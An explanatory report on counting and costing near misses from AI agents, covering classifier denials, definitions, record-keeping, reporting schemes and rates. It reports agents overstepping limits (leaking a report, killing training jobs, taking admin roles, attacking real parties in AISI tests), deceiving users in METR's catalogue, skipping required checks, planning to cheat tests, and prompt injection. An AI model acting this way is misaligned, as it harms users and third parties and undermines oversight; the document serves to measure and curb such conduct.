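# Near-miss accounting for autonomous systems: counting prevented harmful actions and estimating the cost they avoided

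## What a near miss is and why organisations count them

A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. An incident is an event in which harm occurred or something breached a boundary. Near-miss accounting means recording and counting near misses, grading how bad they could have been and sometimes estimating what they would have cost. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospital pharmacies did this long before it was applied to AI agents, which propose many actions while other software checks them and occasionally blocks one.

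An AI agent is a system built around a generative model, usually a language model, that takes actions to pursue a goal. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, gives it tools such as a command line, a browser, a mailbox and a payment system. The agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a command to delete a folder. The scaffolding runs it and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. A coding agent can go through hundreds of these steps on one task while its user does something else.

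A control is anything that can stop one of those actions before it takes effect. Examples are a permission rule ("never write to this directory"), a classifier (a program that judges whether a proposed action looks dangerous), a human who must approve the action, and a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what the action can touch). Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, combines several controls in its auto mode. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), permission rules apply first, and a classifier then looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a refusal, the agent usually tries a safer route or asks the user. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a human to approve actions.

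If a control fails and an agent deletes a customer database, staff can count the lost rows, the hours they spend restoring them and the customers who leave. If the control refuses the command, there is no damage to measure. The organisation has only a *blocked action*, or denial, which is a log entry that might hold the proposed command, the time and the verdict. *Name it to tame it*, a short guide from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats potential harm as a risk, which depends on how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. The log entry contains neither quantity, so somebody has to judge what the command would have done, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

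A blocked action that would probably have caused harm is a *prevented harmful action*. A blocked action that would have done no harm is a *false block*. A harmful action that the control let through is a *miss*, and the log contains no denial for it.

### Three actions that a classifier stopped at Anthropic

Anthropic's post of 7 August 2026 described three cases from the company's own internal use of Claude Code, where auto mode is the default.

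In one near miss, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. This made sense as a way to put the file somewhere reachable, but it would have leaked an internal document. The classifier denied the action, and the software asked the user what to do next. Such cases are difficult largely because, as Anthropic notes, the same transfer of code can be routine or a leak depending on its destination. Anthropic says the classifier now checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before code goes there.

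In another case, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods during a long-running session (a pod is a small group of running programs that a computing cluster schedules as a unit). It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs still running on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they executed.

In the remaining case, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent picked a cloud role with full administrative control at the root of the account. The classifier caught the mismatch between the request and the powers the role would have granted. Anthropic reports that in all three cases the agent then found a safer path by itself or checked with the user.

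Anthropic lists these three cases under the heading "incidents auto mode prevented". They are near misses because nothing harmful ran, but they were not equally close to causing damage. Publishing the report would have exposed it at once, and nobody can reliably recall a file that strangers may have copied. Killing the training jobs would have wasted computing time, though perhaps only the work since each job last saved its progress. Granting the administrator role would have hurt nobody by itself. Harm would have required a further event, such as a thief taking over the account or a later command going wrong with far too much power. A ledger that records each case as "one harm prevented" omits these differences.

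Anthropic chose the cases and published them in a product announcement, without dates or estimates of loss. Another company can still learn a good deal from them, but not how often the classifier stops such actions or how many harmless commands it refused in the same period.

### Learning, measuring and claiming value

Organisations use near-miss records to learn how a system fails, to measure how often it attempts harmful actions, and to claim that the control that stopped those actions is valuable. Claiming value requires much stronger evidence than learning how the system fails.

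One well-described event can be enough to learn from. An opinion piece published by Apolitical describes a case in which the High Court recorded, in July 2026, that formal submissions on behalf of the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, had cited two legal authorities that do not exist. The service said that generative AI may have been the immediate source, and it named inadequate verification as the operative cause. The false citations had passed from one document into another and went unnoticed through the permission stage, but were identified before the main extradition hearing. They did not affect the outcome. The service apologised and reviewed 78 other cases that the same lawyer had handled.

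The Apolitical piece calls that response proportionate but notes that checking one lawyer's cases only shows whether that lawyer repeated the error. Everyone else may still be able to work the same way. It also matters whether a designed check will catch the next false citation, or whether that depends on a reader happening to be suspicious. Answering these questions requires an accurate account of what happened, not a statistic. Organisations can learn as much from an event that ended well through luck as from one that a control stopped. Even a false block is useful, because it shows where a rule is too broad.

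A statement such as "our agents attempt something harmful once in every thousand actions" requires a fixed rule for what counts, a review of each denial and a known total number of actions. It also requires a rule for repeats, because an agent that is refused may try another route, so one attempt at one goal can produce four or five denials. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for incidents, listing as unsolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For blocked actions, a workable unit is the *episode*, which counts all the denials from one attempt at one goal as one.

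Even a consistent count can be misread. According to the Apolitical piece, the number of reported near misses can rise because staff have started to notice problems and speak up. With an automatic control, it can also rise because somebody made the classifier stricter. A firm can't easily check its count against those of other firms either. Sidhu and colleagues found that mature high-risk industries build near-miss surveillance into their detection systems, but that no widely adopted equivalent exists for AI.

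A claim of value is harder still, because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the control. The claim therefore depends on a *baseline*, which is whatever takes the control's place in the comparison and could be nothing at all, a human approver, or the organisation's other controls. It also depends on the *remaining barriers*, the safeguards that would still have stood between the action and the harm if the control had failed. If nightly backups would have restored the deleted database by morning, blocking the deletion saved a morning's work. The *avoided cost* is the expected loss under the baseline minus the expected loss with the control in place, and it can be small even when the control has blocked many alarming actions.

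Companies sometimes use a count of blocked actions as evidence that the blocking was useful. In its post, Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a classifier denial, and calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure shows only that the classifier was active. A classifier that refused harmless commands at random would also produce denials, and might slow legitimate tasks. To show that the classifier was useful, someone would have to read the denials and separate the harmful commands from the harmless ones. They would also need a baseline to estimate its value.

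### What the official and research definitions cover

Anyone who counts near misses needs a rule for what goes in, and the published definitions differ enough to change the total.

The newest official one comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, ten voluntary practices that the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current name for AI, which a recent executive order directs agencies to use in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say they may also suit organisations that deploy such agents.

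They first define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise a policy (explicit or implicit), control or security measure. The operator must have imposed it to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight. The actions need not cause damage, so an agent that gets out of its sandbox and touches nothing outside could already have caused an incident. An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not result in such an incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

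This definition does not clearly cover an action that a control stopped exactly as its designers intended, but the word "foreseeable" is a good reason to include it. Classifiers let some harmful actions through, so if one stops an agent from publishing an internal report today, it is foreseeable that a similar attempt will get past it another day. On that reading, all three of Anthropic's cases qualify. One could object that the risk was never imminent, because the control worked. The agencies also say that near misses may reveal gaps or weaknesses in controls, which fits a narrow escape better than a routine refusal, but they do not exclude routine refusals.

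The agencies define an action as "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it. A footnote gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read, and also mentions models with a deliberately built-in backdoor. The agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, and so not as the primary cause of a control incident. The same exclusion applies to near misses, because the agencies define them by reference to incidents. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review describe the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. They also expect the new definitions, which were written for laboratories, to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

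The exclusion makes sense for research on how agents go wrong unprompted, but it is awkward for a company that stands to lose data. If an agent tries to send a customer list to a stranger, the possible loss is the same whether the attempt originated in the model's own output or in hidden text on a web page, yet only the first can be a near miss under the agencies' definition. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* calls this a blind spot. Its writer co-founded the security company Mitiga and has a commercial interest in the wider view, but the definition does leave a gap for anyone adding up losses. The gap may also reflect how incidents are categorised. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering two parts for its general incident guidance, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and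 a possible second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

Cybersecurity also draws the line between an incident and a near miss in a different place. The US statutory definition of an incident, which the agencies quote for contrast, covers events that "actually or imminently" jeopardise a system or its information. A security team would therefore log an imminent threat as an incident, while the team overseeing the AI agents may log the same event as a near miss. The agencies also distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which an information system is the target, from control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble. For example, an unauthorised payment by an agent can be a control incident without a cyberattack.

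*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which followed a review of more than 30 frameworks and legal instruments. It defines an *AI incident* as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment, and an organisation's financial and reputational losses count as harm to property. An *AI hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. The paper classifies near misses as hazards.

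So an agent that leaves its sandbox and damages nothing is an incident for the US agencies and a hazard for the OECD. The OECD's category is also much wider than "near miss", because a hazard can be a standing condition, such as a badly designed permission scheme that has not yet caused a problem, whereas a near miss is an event that happened at a particular time. The OECD's definition of use includes intentional misuse, so an action that stems from an injected instruction can also be a hazard. Some other definitions merge incidents and hazards. Sidhu and colleagues record that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts an alleged "harm or near harm event" as an incident.

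Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues at IBM (2026) use the term differently. In *Near-Miss*, it means a case in which an agent skips a check that company policy requires, but the outcome is correct anyway. Their main example is an airline that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. A customer says they booked this morning and asks to cancel, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking. If the customer told the truth, the database ends up correct, and the agent passes any test that checks only the final state. In another example, a patient booking a clinic appointment mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price, and almost every agent accepts this without checking.

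Rabinovich and colleagues built a test that looks for near misses in an agent's transcript. For each action that changes data, their software loads code that expresses the relevant policy and finds which facts the policy depends on. It then searches the earlier part of the conversation for any read-only query that could have supplied those facts. More than one query may qualify. The booking date, for example, appears both in the reservation's details and in a separate timestamp lookup. If the agent made none of these queries, the action is a near miss. The researchers ran six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each, and found such failures in 8–17% of the conversations that involved a data-changing action, even where the final result was right. The customers were simulated and the models all date from early 2026 or before, one from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to agents in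 use today.

This type of event can occur elsewhere. No control stopped the action, and it complied with the policy only because the customer was honest. A log of denials would contain no such cases, so a firm that counts only blocked actions as near misses will leave out those where luck prevented a violation, which are arguably more worrying.

### Six cases, sorted

The table applies the US and OECD definitions to six short cases. The last column gives a treatment that suits a firm interested in its own losses. The cases are invented, except for the report in the first row, which follows Anthropic's account, and the airline refund, which adapts the IBM example.

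| Case | NIST, NSA and CISA | OECD, after Perset and Aranda | In the firm's own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stopped by a control.** An agent tries to publish an internal report on a public site; a classifier refuses. | Near miss | Hazard | Near miss; prevented harmful action |
| **Stopped by luck.** An agent refunds a ticket without checking the booking date; the customer was honest. | Unclear: perhaps a near miss, perhaps an incident if the skipped check is a significant breach | Hazard | Near miss, with no blocked action |
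| **Withdrawn by the agent.** An agent drafts a command to wipe a live database and drops it before submitting it. | Near miss only if the risk was foreseeable or imminent | Hazard at most | Neither; a note for learning |
| **Harmless but blocked.** An agent tries to delete its own scratch files; a classifier refuses. | Neither | Neither | False block |
| **Caused by injected instructions.** Hidden text on a web page leads an agent to try to email out a customer list; a classifier refuses. | Outside the definition | Hazard | Near miss; prevented harmful action, with an attacker noted as the cause |
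| **Only in a test.** In a sealed test with made-up accounts, an agent tries to wire money out; a control refuses. | Near miss, since evaluations are in scope | Doubtful, as no real money was in reach | Separate test tally; no harm prevented |

The withdrawn command is the most debatable row. Models draft and discard a great deal, so counting withdrawn commands as near misses would make the total depend on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. The case also differs from Anthropic's three, where the agent changed course after the classifier had refused. Somebody who wants to know what a model is inclined to do would surely still want to see the withdrawn command.

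The test row applies only if the test environment was actually sealed. TechRadar reports that in some of Anthropic's evaluations, the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Outside organisations were affected. An event therefore belongs in the test tally only when the people who ran the test have confirmed what the agent could reach, however the environment was labelled.

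### The example firm

The example firm is an invented company whose agents handle code, customer records and payments. In one month, the firm's control reviews 100,000 actions proposed by the agents, of which 100 are harmful. It blocks 83 of the harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones.

| Example firm, one month (invented figures) | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 prevented harmful actions | about 400 false blocks | about 483 |
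| Allowed | 17 misses | about 99,500 | about 99,517 |
| Total | 100 | about 99,900 | 100,000 |

The firm's dashboard shows 483 denials. If a manager presents all of them as harm averted, the claim is nearly six times too high, and only a review of the denials can identify the 83 that blocked harmful actions. The 17 harmful actions that were not blocked are harder to find. Some will cause visible damage, but others will go unnoticed because a backup existed or a stranger deleted an email unread. Those are near misses too, though they don't appear in the log of denials. The total of 100 harmful actions is known only because this example is invented, and a real firm has to start from the 483 denials and estimate the rest.

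## Recording a blocked action and deciding whom to tell

To judge a denial a week later, the example firm's reviewers need the command, the time and the verdict from the log. They also need to know what the user had asked for, what the agent could reach and what it did next. Some of this context may be gone by then, so the firm has to decide in advance what to keep.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group the necessary information into activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used. They want all of this because the same bad command can have different causes. The developer may have written a poor system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every request), a web page may have contained hidden instructions, or the agent may have misread a clear request. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in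 *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. Their list adds what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, and which other agents it delegated work to. An agent assembles its tools and data while it works, so the conditions behind an event may never have existed during testing.

### The record, field by field

The table shows one record from the example firm. All its entries are invented.

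| Field | Entry | Why the firm needs it later |
|---|---|---|
| Task given | "Send the finance team a summary of overdue invoices" | To judge whether the action went beyond the request |
| Proposed action | Email the full customer table, 38,000 rows, to an outside accountant | To estimate the size of the possible loss |
| Permissions held | Read the customer table; send email to any address | To check that the action could have worked, and to decide which powers to remove |
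| Control and reason | Classifier, version 14: personal data leaving the firm | To compare controls, and to notice when a stricter version has raised the count |
| What the agent did next | Tried a shared link (refused), then asked the user | To group denials into episodes, and to check that the harm did not happen by another route |
| Remaining barriers | Mail filter looks only for card numbers; nobody can recall a sent email | To estimate what would have happened without the classifier |
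| Verdict and confidence | First reviewer: harmful, 90% sure. Second reviewer: harmful, 70% sure | To separate prevented harm from false blocks, and to carry the doubt into later estimates |

The permissions field can show that a block prevented nothing. For example, if the agent had no permission to send email outside the firm, the message would have failed even without the classifier. Reviewers should also record the remaining barriers as they stood on the day of the block, since someone may add a backup or remove a filter before anyone estimates the avoided cost.

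The two reviewers should judge separately, with the first verdict hidden from the second reviewer, so that the firm can measure how far they agree. In the Agent Incident Registry, a public catalogue of agent failures, one curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person then checked all of them with those labels in view. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports no figure for how far the reviewers agreed.

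Keeping full records is risky because the record of a blocked leak may contain the data that the control stopped from leaking. Pustozerova and colleagues' experts warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. One solution is to put a description in the record and keep the attachment in a store that few people can open.

Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months where its logging rules apply, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that builds up slowly. Even ordinary failures can take months to surface. TechRadar reports that a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, by which time a firm that deletes its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of it.

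### Why the agent's explanation is not evidence

The record has no field for the agent's reasons. If a reviewer asks the agent why it tried to email the customer table, it will usually produce a fluent answer. But the model generates that answer the same way it generates any other text, so it may not describe what led to the command.

Sometimes the agent's account is misleading in a way that would help the agent reach its goal. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a research organisation that tests AI models, contained 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent's behaviour included some deception as well as some overreach, and in five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcripts or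 other logs. Ordinary monitoring could therefore have caught every case, but someone relying on the agent's own report would have missed some.

METR scores each case on those two axes. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from staying within the task's bounds, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting an active human investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places the case within its tier, rating overreach by how hard a human would have found it to achieve the same thing and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

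A firm could add both scores to its record, since a verdict of "harmful" doesn't show whether the agent hid anything. The scores do not measure loss, though, and an agent that deleted a database through an honest misreading would not enter the catalogue. The grading also has a weakness, because the grader, Opus 4.7, is an Anthropic model and 21 of the 44 cases come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. METR lists seven of those 21 under Opus 4.7 itself. According to the lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, the practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 recommend that humans verify key facts and that models from outside the originating family cross-check them.

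The same practices include keeping time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that the agent cannot reach. TechRadar's writer treats the agent's account of itself as a claim that needs checking, so he would also collect logs the agent does not write, from systems that receive its requests, such as the identity provider or the mail server.

An agent's written reasoning is worth keeping as a lead when it shows a plan, but the absence of a plan proves little. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation of an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning plainly showed a plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also cite a finding that penalising such reasoning during training can lead models to hide the behaviour. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, proposes that near-miss records separate observed behaviour from hypotheses about what the agent intended. The agent's explanation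 belongs with the hypotheses.

### From denials to episodes

The example firm's log for this invented month contains 483 denials, and its reviewers confirm that 83 of them blocked harmful actions. When the reviewers group those 83 by what the agent was trying to achieve, they count only 40 episodes, because agents retry. Of these episodes, 22 had one denial, eight had two denials, five had three and four had five. In the remaining episode, one agent tried ten times to free space on a full disk by deleting other teams' files.

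The firm needs both totals. The classifier judged each command separately, so the 83 denials are the right figure for measuring how well it recognises harmful commands. The 40 episodes are a better basis for estimating the avoided cost, because an agent can leak a given customer list to a given stranger only once. Counting a full loss for each denial would roughly double the estimate.

A workable rule is to count blocked actions as one episode if they come from the same task, aim at the same result and have no new human instruction between them. If an agent is blocked from deleting a database and later in the same task is blocked from emailing out a customer list, that is two episodes. If it hands the deletion to a second agent, which is also blocked, that is still one episode, but reviewers can only see this if the log records the delegation. If a faulty template leads agents in twelve separate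 sessions to try the same harmful action, the rule gives twelve episodes, but the record should note the common cause, since one correction to the template would stop them all from recurring.

If an agent keeps retrying a command and the control blocks four versions but misses the fifth, the harm was not prevented, and the firm has to remove the whole episode from its tally of prevented harm. In the example, none of the 17 misses belongs to any of the 40 episodes. A real firm would have to check this using the field that records what the agent did next.

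The number of denials per episode also depends on the software's configuration. Anthropic's auto mode returns approval to a human after three refusals in a row. Under that rule, the agent with the full disk would have stopped at three denials, which would have removed seven from the log. The four episodes of five denials could have lost up to eight more in total. The number of episodes would still have been 40.

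The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced the same counting problem in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August, describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times across seven models. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it.

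AISI says the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained line of activity by one agent, and it declared a single security incident. The same few days can therefore be counted as 19 actions, 10 affected runs or one incident. The count that shows how often a run went wrong is 10 out of 122, but it combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two actions in one of its 35. The other five models had no such actions in their combined 44 runs. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages about reusable accounts and files, which later agents found and used.

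AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so this was a hazard by the OECD's definitions, although AISI calls it an incident. The case also shows why the record needs a field for remaining barriers. A more hurried maintainer might have accepted the code, and AISI writes that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

The Agent Incident Registry has to merge duplicates because several outlets report the same event. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidates. They linked likely duplicates by shared identifiers, quotations, dates and similar titles, and the curator checked every proposed link. Merging removed 115 candidates and left 487 records. A campaign that spreads through many files or hits many victims still gets one record. A vulnerability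 and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question of whether harm occurred. The researchers keep a record of each merge decision so that others can check the total. A firm can similarly have a program propose episodes, have a person confirm them, and keep every original denial in a log.

The registry also separates actual harm from demonstrated capability. A generative system itself acted in 336 records, and 81 of these (24%) involved harm to a real party. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this share as a risk of harm, because it mostly reflects how cases come to light. Across the full catalogue, only five of the 285 records from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records from attacks and failures in the field. Leaving out the ten websites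 that contributed most would raise the 24% to 40%.

Enkrypt AI's registry website, *Agent Incident*, lists the facts coded for each record, including whether a safeguard held. But Kumar and colleagues leave safeguard outcomes out of their statistics because too few sources describe them adequately. Public reports are therefore a poor source on how often safeguards work, and a firm that wants to know has to keep its own record.

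### Getting people to report what no control stopped

Software can log every denied action, but it will not log that an approver nearly clicked "yes" to a destructive command. Somebody has to notice such near misses and report them. Chemical plants and airlines have worked for decades on getting people to do this.

*Near-Miss Incident Management in the Chemical Process Industry* (Phimister, Oktem and colleagues, 2003) draws on more than 100 interviews at 20 chemical and pharmaceutical sites and divides the handling of a near miss into seven stages. Someone recognises the event, reports it, and passes the report to the people responsible for dealing with it. Those people look for the causes, choose a remedy, tell those who must carry it out, and check that the work was done. Each stage depends on the one before it, so an event that nobody reports never reaches the analysts.

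For blocked actions, an automatic control handles the first two stages, and the difficulty moves to the third. The example firm cannot usefully send all 483 denials to one inbox. It might send false blocks to whoever maintains the rule, send harmful attempts to the team that owns the agent, and alert the security staff to anything involving injected instructions. If the hidden instructions came from someone else's web page, the firm should probably warn the page's owner too. The last stage is easy to neglect after a successful block because nothing broke and no customer is waiting for a repair.

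NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, collects written accounts of unsafe events from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, had started its own reporting programme in 1975. It handed the reports to NASA because people were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding an account to the database. The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. Under certain conditions, a pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA can still record the violation.

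Protection of this kind changes the reporter's incentives. A pilot who admits to misreading an altitude takes a personal risk, while most of the benefit goes to other pilots. If nobody else noticed the mistake, the pilot can stay silent without penalty. Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) describes how reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year after Denmark gave controllers confidentiality and immunity from punishment under a 2001 law. Much of that increase surely came from greater willingness to report rather than greater danger. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA merges several reports of one event into a single incident, and that NASA says its reports cannot be used to measure how often such events happen or to establish a stable trend.

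A report of a blocked action can reflect badly on the people around an AI agent, even though the agent itself has no licence to lose. An engineer may have given the agent far too much access, or an approver may have stopped reading the requests. A team responsible for a classifier has little reason to look for the classifier's misses if the team's bonus depends on finding few. The example firm would probably receive more reports if it promised to keep them out of performance reviews, except in cases of deliberate misconduct.

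### Sharing near misses outside the firm

NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting, which is formal notification to a designated authority, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Near misses are currently communicated almost entirely through information sharing.

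The October 2026 practices follow this pattern. According to the National Law Review's summary, organisations should first meet their legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's AI centre and its counterpart at the NSA. These reports should focus on the unsanctioned actions and what explains them, not only on which systems were compromised. The practices also recommend preserving rejected actions and tool calls, along with model weights and network logs, "to the extent necessary to investigate the incident". This officially recognises denials as evidence. The recommendation does not clearly apply to a firm whose agents have had no incident, but a firm cannot recover denials it has already deleted, so it makes sense to keep them from the start.

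The lawyers see some legal risk because the practices don't address legal privilege, which can keep an internal investigation out of an opponent's hands, and because long retention may conflict with duties to hold as little personal data as possible. They advise companies to settle both matters before an incident. MeriTalk reports that NIST is also considering updating its log-management guidance to cover AI telemetry and forensic evidence.

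In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* presents the proposal as a draft for comment. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system enters a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no right to. They would also have to report "certain near misses". Members would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials, send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their remedies within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports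 a 72-hour limit for notifying customers.

An Nvidia vice president told Axios that NASA's system was the model for SAFE, and compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. But flight recorders serve accident investigators, whereas NASA's system depends on people who volunteer what they saw, and protects them for doing so. SAFE promises confidentiality, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* says it focuses on shared learning instead of blame. However, Axios reports that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect a company that discloses something damaging.

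That omission matters most for near misses. A company whose agent broke into somebody else's system may expect the victim to find out, so reporting adds little risk. If the company's own control stopped the agent, often nobody outside knows, and a report creates a document that a litigant might later demand. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part of SAFE, because incidents in which an agent probes a boundary and fails never get published. Another Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", and the alliance is counting on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats. That habit might be enough to get companies to share technical details of an attack, but it is less clear that they will volunteer embarrassing facts about their own agents.

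*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It treats the "level of risk materialization" as a basic design choice, meaning whether a system covers only harm that has happened or also harm that could have happened. The main AI laws mostly cover only harm that has happened.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Does a blocked action count? |
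|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | An event that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | No |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | A serious incident | Not alone; near-miss data can support a report |
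| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception by a model | Only, perhaps, under the deception clause |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Events close to California's list | As in California |

California's deception clause is the closest thing to a duty to report near misses. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. An attempt to publish an internal report would fall far short of that threshold. California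 allows 15 days for a report, and New York allows 72 hours.

The European duties also take effect in stages. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but amendments defer the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the United States, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

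The example firm uses agents but does not develop frontier models, so the two state laws would not require it to report any of its 40 episodes. The European rules do not cover actions that a control stopped. The 17 misses need a separate check, because if European customers' personal data went to a stranger in one of them, the firm may have 72 hours to notify the regulator under the EU's general data protection law, whether an agent or an employee sent the data.

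## From a count of blocks to a rate

The example firm's dashboard showed 483 denials in a month. Suppose it shows 966 the next month. The agents may have done twice as much work, somebody may have made the classifier stricter, or the agents may have started attempting more harmful actions. The firm can't distinguish these explanations from the raw count alone. It needs to know how often its agents propose harmful actions and how often its control makes each kind of error.

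The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that the control lets through, which at the firm is 17 out of 100, or 17%. The *false-block rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, which is about 400 out of 99,900, or 0.4%. People easily confuse the false-block rate with the share of blocks that are mistaken, which is more than four in five at the firm because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one.

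### How many denials are correct

Let *p* be the share of reviewed actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-block rate. The control correctly blocks a share *p*(1 − *m*) of all reviewed actions and wrongly blocks a share (1 − *p*)*f*. So the share of denials that are correct is:

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

For the example firm, *p* is 0.001, *m* is 0.17 and *f* is 0.004. The top of the fraction is 0.00083 and the bottom is about 0.00483, which gives 17%, or 83 denials out of 483. (The miss rate is also 17%, but that is a coincidence.)

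The table keeps both error rates fixed and changes only how often the agents propose something harmful. All its figures are invented.

| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Correct blocks | False blocks | All denials | Share of denials that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 408 | 2% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 483 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 1,226 | 68% |

Agents that never attempt anything harmful would still produce 400 denials a month. If they attempted 100 harmful actions, the total would rise by only about a fifth, which somebody watching it might not notice. At these error rates, half the denials would be correct only if about one action in 208 were harmful. Similarly, when doctors screen healthy people for a rare disease, even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms.

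Published figures for *p* are scarce. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If the firm's agents attempted harm at a rate of 0.01%, only 2% of its denials would be correct. But a completion is a piece of model output, not an action under review, and the figure includes only what the monitoring detected. At best, it suggests the order of magnitude of *p*.

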